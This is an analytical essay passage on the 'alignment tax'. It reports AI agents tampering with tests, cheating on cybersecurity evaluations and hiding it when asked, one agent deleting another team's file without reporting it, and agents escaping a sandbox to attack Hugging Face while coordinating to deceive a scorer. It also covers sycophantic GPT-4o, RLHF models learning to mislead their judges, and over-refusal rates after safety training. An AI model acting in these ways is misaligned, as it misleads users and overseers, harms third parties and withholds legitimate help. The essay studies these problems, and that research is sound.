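In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used projection on reasoning models ranging from distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters to the full DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. A short supervised stage first teaches the model to assess whether a request is dangerous. Reinforcement learning then trains it on harmful requests, harmless requests and reasoning problems together.

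The title calls the rewards "verifiable", which is true for mathematics and code, where a program can compare the answer with a known one or run the code. The safety rewards, however, depend on an AI system's judgement. GPT-4o scores each response against guidelines that another model has written for that prompt. Its scoring is more detailed than one overall mark, with separate marks for recognising the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful advice alongside the refusal.

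SAVeR² projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, meaning their overlap is negative. OGPSA always removes the overlap, even when the safety step would have improved general ability, so it is designed to reach a tax of zero at best. SAVeR² keeps positive overlap, so its tax could be negative.

| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | Safe responses on WildJailbreak: before | After | Average on five general tests: before | After |
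|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.0% | 100% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The full R1's score on a test of whether its reasoning recognises the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The small gains at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters may not be negative taxes, because SAVeR² trained these models on mathematics and code as well as safety. A rival could do the same reasoning training and leave out the safety part. Testing for a negative tax would require a comparison with models trained on the reasoning problems alone, which the main results don't include.

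Projection seems to have contributed little. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH-500 before this training, 93.1% after training with projection, and 90.6% after training without it. Mixing the data and using reinforcement learning probably account for most of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results, though the models differ too.

Sun, Liu and colleagues write that their projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is roughly true of the reasoning scores, but a model can keep its full mathematics score and still become much less useful if it refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and it was 47.7% when the training data included no harmless requests.

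Safety tuning doesn't always raise over-refusal this much. *STAR-S* (2026) taught a 14-billion-parameter distilled model to reason about safety rules, and its over-refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 11.6%. RealSafe-R1, another method in the same comparison, raised it to 21.7%.

### The cost in different languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* measures the cost where over-refusal is most likely, using 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, then ran them on four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and on a version of each model without its safety training. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer in each pair, and the "safety cost" is how often it preferred the version without safety training.

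Developers don't release helpful-only versions of these models, so the researchers substituted models that had been modified to mostly stop refusing. Comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts reveals a direction associated with refusing, which can then be removed by projecting the model's weights. OGPSA uses the same projection operation to protect general ability.

In most of the models, safety tuning reduced the usefulness of answers more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. In a check on three of the models, the judge preferred the version without refusals in 32% of English comparisons, 36% of Chinese, 41% of Thai and 44% of Korean. Refusals explained only part of the difference. On two of the three prompt sets, refusal rates were nearly equal across languages, and the answers differed mainly in how usable and complete they were.

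All four of those figures are below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the model with its safety training, even on prompts chosen to provoke false refusals. This is a negative alignment tax if taken literally, but the comparison may overstate the benefit of safety training, because removing the refusal direction can also damage a model's other abilities, as the researchers acknowledge. The differences between languages are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the removal affected all the languages about equally on ordinary tasks.

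The researchers also trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base to test the effect of safety training directly. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then one received 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the model without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only 41.6% on average in the other languages. Removing refusals from the released Qwen3-32B had given the same order, with English highest at 57.4%. The two methods therefore agree, but only in the one model family where safety training reduces usefulness most in English, apparently because it hardly took effect in other languages. The opposite finding for the other three families still relies on removing refusals from released models.

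### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

Huang and colleagues found a trade-off, but OpenAI had earlier reported progress on both sides at once. *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models for safety. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then showed the model the relevant safety rules along with each prompt, had it reason about them and answer, and deleted the rules from the resulting examples. Supervised training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules by itself. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was given the rules.

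The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. This makes sense because telling the two kinds of request apart takes reasoning. In one example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, recognized that the user wanted help hiding from the police, and refused.

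However, OpenAI compared o1 with other models rather than with o1 before its safety training. A helpful-only o1 would have refused almost nothing, so safety training can hardly have reduced its false refusals. OpenAI also gives no mathematics or science scores from before and after the training. Its results show that better reasoning can make a model safer at the same rate of false refusals, but a negative alignment tax would require safety training to make the model more capable.

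Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, praised the results but pointed out that they concern only whether a model follows OpenAI's content policy. Learning the rules thoroughly wouldn't stop a capable model with bad goals from deceiving people in ways the rules don't cover. The attacks in the tests were also designed for models that didn't reason about safety rules.

OpenAI's next method trains a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of deciding only whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tested it on two models built like o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. The patterns were similar in both comparisons, which is evidence that a controlled experiment can predict results in a flagship product. Because both models in the controlled experiment had safety training, it can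 show which kind leaves a model more useful, but not how useful either model would be without safety training.

### How far the results carry over

The content of the safety training seems to matter more than its order in explaining why OpenAI's results look so much better, since OpenAI also added safety after training the model to be helpful. Huang and colleagues trained their models only on refusals, going through the examples five times. SAVeR² included reasoning problems and harmless requests as well, and OpenAI's safety examples contained reasoning written by its own model.

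On this evidence, model size doesn't explain it either. SAVeR² changed general scores by less than 2 points at every size from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. In the OGPSA experiments, ordinary supervised safety training lowered instruction-following by 5 points in a model with half a billion parameters, 3 points at 3 billion and 7 points at 7 billion. Bai and colleagues found severe alignment taxes only in small models, but their training taught helpfulness as well as refusal.

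Frontier developers should therefore expect careless safety training to cause the same kinds of damage, but not a 31-point loss. They use reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues didn't test, and they can mix in far more data and discard a version that fails its reasoning tests. The closest public evidence is SAVeR²'s run on the full R1, which used 1,024 processors and lowered the model's MMLU score by about 1 point. R1 was a leading model in early 2025 but is now far behind the best models, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a day's work as an agent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies published by then still left a slight loss.

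## What users reward: sycophancy in GPT-4o and cheating by coding agents

The usual evidence for a negative alignment tax is that people prefer the aligned model, as they preferred InstructGPT. This evidence holds only if people prefer models that serve them better. Users often reward flattery, so their preference for a sycophantic model doesn't show that it serves them better. Customers usually dislike reward hacking, however. When a coding agent alters a failing test instead of fixing the program, the people who notice complain.

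### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable".

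As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together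 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal gives the flattering answer an extra 0.12 points, and another change gives it 0.10. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training makes the model more flattering.

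Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with other people's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its own rules discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. The company released the model because it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

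This update had a negative alignment tax when it was released, by the standard that made InstructGPT a success. OpenAI had trained the model further on human feedback, and the users in the test approved of it, even though it had become less aligned.

OpenAI's two accounts propose different remedies. In the first, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of, but somebody can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees. In the second, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This remedy is stronger because it lets the company overrule its users' approval.

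Market pressure also helped correct the problem. Users complained loudly about the update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI says the A/B test gave a different result because it lacked the right signals. A thumbs-up records how one answer felt, and one flattering answer can be pleasant. Users can see the pattern more easily after fifty such answers, or when they compare their conversations in public. But complaints push a developer to reduce sycophancy only until users stop noticing it, which may happen well before it is gone.

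### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments since then suggest that many people prefer sycophancy, within limits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants had more trust in both the competence and the morality of a sycophantic model, even though talking to it made their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

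People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So a developer would be wrong to treat these choices as judgments of usefulness.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They measured accuracy with two standard tests, one that asked neutral questions and one in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

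| Instructions to the model | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under repeated pressure | Respect rating, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction rating, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% | | |
| None (the default model) | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
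| Agree even against the facts | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

If a developer replaced the default model with the version that puts accuracy first, the alignment tax would be negative when measured by accuracy under pressure (59.6 − 81.9 = −22.3 points) but positive when measured by user satisfaction (about +0.64 on a five-point scale). On neutral questions, there would be almost no tax either way.

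These results don't show that people want false answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different task. Their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed with them. A more tactful assistant might be just as accurate without the lower ratings. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and their writing improved by about the same amount whichever version they used. Flattery did no measurable harm, though the emails may have been too easy for any harm to show.

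The default model's ratings were no worse than those of the two deliberately sycophantic versions, so developers would have gained nothing by making it more agreeable. But it was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, it gave the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This was a year after OpenAI promised to steer its models away from sycophancy. Users' reactions seem to have discouraged the excessive sycophancy of April 2025 but left much ordinary agreeableness in place.

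### Convincing answers that are wrong

A model trained on approval can learn to exploit the mistakes people make when they check its work. Unlike flattery, this is hidden from users, so they don't know to complain. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks whose correct answers were known. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

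For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to learn a reward for programming. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward predicted human judgements almost as well as one human's judgements predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

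Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
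|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The alignment tax was therefore clearly negative when measured by approval but about zero when measured by correctness.

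The question-answering model got better at defending wrong answers after training. It invented authoritative-sounding statistics and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through. The programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so people relied on running tests, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one case, its judge accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and was rejected.

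People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The problem came from rewarding an imperfect judgement of correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

It is less certain how far this applies to current products. The models had 7 billion parameters and were weak even by 2024 standards. The programming reward was designed to imitate hurried checking, and judges with more time would have caught more mistakes. But customers are often hurried too, and today's agents produce much longer work than the programs these judges had ten minutes to check.

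### When the customer pays for the cheating

A company that uses a coding agent to fix a bug gains nothing if the agent edits the test that revealed it. The test passes, but the bug remains, and the company may not find out until its customers do. Agents learn to cheat this way because developers often reward them whenever the tests pass, no matter how.

Stopping coding agents from cheating should make them both safer and more useful, and people do complain about the cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from 2025 and 2026. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faking a measured result and 45 as tampering with tests, and one complaint could have several labels. Far more, 1,566, were about agents doing more than the user had asked. Nobody has verified the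 complaints, and they leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

The same collection contains 328 complaints of sycophancy, more than of reward hacking, which suggests that users don't always enjoy it. The complaints come from sites such as GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Programmers who want to know whether their code works have a practical reason to dislike an agent that wrongly says it does. People may enjoy agreement about their opinions but resent it when it wastes their time.

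Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity test. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from a file in the test system. Only 26.1% of attempts were solved honestly. If developers stopped the cheating and the models solved no more tasks honestly, the pass rate would fall by 15.4 points. That would look like a large alignment tax, although customers would have lost nothing of value.

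Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions made cheating more common. The models also switched from searching the web to probing the test system. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

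### How cheating spreads

Safety researchers worry about reward hacking because a model that learns to cheat during training may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic published research on such models in August 2026, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that is common, a developer who removes cheating because customers hate it also removes a cause of faults that customers would never have reported.

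Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents they work with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record.

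Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A customer who catches one agent and sends its work back may leave the cheat where other agents can copy it, so customers' complaints have to reach the developer and change the training.

The developer's remedy also matters, because a penalty works only on cheating that somebody detects. Uesato and colleagues gave a similar warning about manipulation. Suppose agents cheat on 100 tasks and customers notice 60 of them. New training then removes 90% of the noticeable cheating and 10% of the rest. Noticed cases fall from 60 to 6 and unnoticed cases from 40 to 36, which leaves 42. Customers see a 90% improvement, but cheating has fallen by 58%.

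### Cheating rates in December 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker publicly compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant five times and counted cases where an agent tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

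| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
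| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its tie with Fable 5.2 doesn't show that the two models cheat at the same rate. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Absolute rates also depend heavily on the task and the prompt. Kouremetis found that stricter instructions cut cheating to about a quarter. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't mean that it would cheat on 0.8% of a customer's jobs.

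Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell widely used coding agents, had the seven lowest rates. This doesn't establish that the market rewards honest agents, because commercial strength doesn't reliably predict the rates. Google is also a strong competitor, and its models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The safest models on one test also aren't necessarily the safest on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

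Gray Swan didn't measure sales, and even a perfect correlation between sales and honesty would have several possible explanations. Customers might choose agents because they cheat less. Successful companies might have more money to repair flawed training tasks. More capable agents might cheat less because they can do the job without a shortcut. Or a company might care about both safety and product quality. A model's age also matters, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty models from a handful of developers are too few to separate these explanations.

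Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained against reward hacking. Researchers could measure the alignment tax by comparing how often each version completes tasks honestly, and a developer could test whether the market rewards the training by seeing which version customers are still using after a few months. If customers stayed with the more honest version, even a developer unconcerned with safety would have a commercial reason to choose it. Once rivals adopted the training too, the tax would be negative compared with the version without it but close to zero compared with the strongest rival, as happened with much of InstructGPT's advantage.

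### What buyers can see

Sycophancy and test tampering suggest a limited rule, that the market corrects faults buyers can both see and dislike. A broken program is such a fault once somebody runs it. Moderate flattery is not, because many people like it. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment would certainly have disliked the persuasive wrong answers, but they didn't know the answers were wrong. User approval is therefore good evidence of a negative tax when users can see and dislike the fault being corrected, and poor evidence otherwise.

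Experts can look for faults that buyers miss, publish what they find and damage a careless company's reputation. Gray Swan's tracker is meant to work this way. In a TechCrunch interview, carried in Ukrainian by InternetUA as *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the company's co-founder Zico Kolter said he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top", with developers competing on safety as well as capability. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published the day the tracker launched, introduced a safety index to help users and decision-makers choose between models.

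A fault can also put a developer's reputation at risk without any customer noticing it, because its victims can make it public. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

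Expert buyers may even help correct faults that users enjoy, because the person who pays for an assistant is often not the person who uses it. A hospital buying an assistant for its doctors has good reason to want one that contradicts them when they are wrong, even if the doctors would rate it lower. Such a buyer can now consult Gray Swan's published tests for sycophancy and cheating. Someone who chooses a chatbot for personal advice is also its user, and a published score may not persuade them to give up an assistant that makes them feel understood.

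This reply extends the rule beyond problems that customers notice and complain about, but only to problems that experts can detect. Artificial Analysis measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which doesn't show whether they cheat or flatter users. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks. Experts also have trouble detecting reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and therefore plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one.

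Planted faults make measurements dependable, but a detector that works on them may fail on faults that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues tried a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It was nearly perfect at catching flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

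## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability

Researchers often support claims about safety methods with benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness or resistance to misuse. If a benchmark score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can raise it by building a bigger model and then present the gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice by analogy with greenwashing and found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined could be used this way.

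### One score for general ability

Ren and colleagues gathered results for 26 chat models and 27 pretrained models, all with downloadable weights and between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. Each model took twelve capability tests, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The researchers put every test on the same scale, where 0 is the average model and 1 is one standard deviation better, and combined the results into a single number:

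capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. A standard technique, principal component analysis, picks the weights that spread the models' scores out as widely as possible, so tests whose results tend to rise and fall together count for more. The resulting score accounted for 71% of the variation in results among chat models and 78% among pretrained ones. One of the researchers later wrote that a plain average would probably have led to similar conclusions.

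They then adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose four models take one test of how well they avoid common misconceptions and another of how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass safety training.

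| Model | Capability score | Avoiding misconceptions | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 38 | 60 |
| B | −1 | 54 | 76 |
| C | 1 | 50 | 52 |
| D | 3 | 66 | 68 |

For four models, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. On misconceptions, only B and C differ in rank, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On jailbreaks, the differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1 places, so the correlation is 1 − 10/10 = 0.

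Now a developer trains model B with a new method. Its capability score rises from −1 to 1, and both of its safety scores rise by 8 points. The straight line that best fits the four misconception scores climbs 4 points for each unit of capability, so the 2-unit gain alone would be expected to add 8 points. The line for jailbreaks is flat, so greater ability doesn't explain the improvement there. The developer could claim a negative alignment tax on either test, but only the jailbreak result suggests the method did something specific to safety.

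### Which benchmarks rise and which fall

These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
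| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

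The capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks at the top of the table measure capability about as well as the capability tests do. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

GPQA and QuALITY look out of place in a list of safety benchmarks. Researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check. These experiments can be useful if they compare how well people supervise with and without some form of help. But a higher GPQA score only reflects more scientific knowledge, and Huang and colleagues used the same test to measure how much ability safety training had removed.

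Even two measures of the same property can give opposite results. Ren and colleagues tested calibration in two ways. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96. For a model that is right a fraction a of the time and always states confidence c, the Brier score for whether its answers are right is

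(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and only 80% confident is badly calibrated, yet it scores 0.07. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" after merely making a model more accurate.

### What this does to claims of a negative tax

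Several claims in earlier sections depend on measures from the top half of the table. The labellers' preference for InstructGPT is the same kind of evidence as a vote in Chatbot Arena. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported better TruthfulQA scores after RLHF. The main evidence for process supervision was a score on MATH, which Ren and colleagues count as a capability test. They complained that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to describe step-by-step feedback that improves mathematics, instead of work on a distinct safety problem. When a safety measure rises with general ability, improvement on both doesn't show that a method did anything specific to safety.

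However, a correlation across 26 different models doesn't show what one method did to one model. Comparing the same model before and after training is much better evidence of that. InstructGPT and the GPT-3 of the same size had the same pretraining, and the later exam tests on GPT-4 suggest that RLHF adds little ability, so we shouldn't dismiss InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information as a side effect of greater capability.

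*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.47. This correlation is misleading as evidence that ability protects models, because it shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average. A model that did unusually well on general knowledge in a particular language was hardly any safer in that language.

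A property that rises with ability may still matter. People who take medical advice from a chatbot need it to be truthful, whatever made it so. A high correlation also doesn't mean that greater ability will solve the problem. If the four invented models had scored 38, 40, 39 and 41 on misconceptions, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the most capable model would be hardly better than the least capable. A commenter made a similar point on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post in which Ren and colleagues summarised their findings. One of the researchers agreed that a benchmark on which all models score alike is usually harder to use for safetywashing.

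### Does the correlation come from ability?

Another commenter objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and that their developers had probably put more safety work into them. Safety work could then produce the correlation that makes a benchmark look like a capability test. For example, if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP scores might start to rise with ability. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with ability by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

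One of the researchers replied, conceding that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models are included. The researcher defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which problems will persist, and suggested comparing models made with the same techniques. Training clearly makes a difference. On the human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 among pretrained models but −0.31 among chat models. The choice of models and tests may matter too. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation for chat models was −0.37 in one version of the study but 0.29 in the conference version, where Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and slightly different capability tests.

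Later studies have found the same instability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are safe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising harmful and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. So whether the same test looks like a capability test can depend on how it is scored.

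Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40. Among models with similar capability scores, safety varied considerably by developer. This fits the idea that developers' choices affect safety separately from ability, though the study can't show which choices mattered.

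### Repeating the analysis with more benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest extension so far. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. They checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, instead of calculating one capability score. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to others in their own category. The relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so the more capable models did worse. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

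One example is BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for new models. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, so a company could report less bias after improving only its model's reasoning.

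Scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them don't just measure general ability. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second, and no other pair of categories was as clearly distinct. But a method can raise the refusal score by making a model refuse more of everything, as SAVeR² partly did, so a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark sufficient by itself. The results also depended on format, since benchmarks that use an AI judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that share a subject.

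*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the part of truthfulness that rises with ability from the part that doesn't. The researchers gave models a reason to say something false, for example by asking them to draft a press statement, and then asked neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the models believed. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). TruthfulQA mixes knowledge and honesty, and its strong correlation with capability probably comes from the knowledge part.

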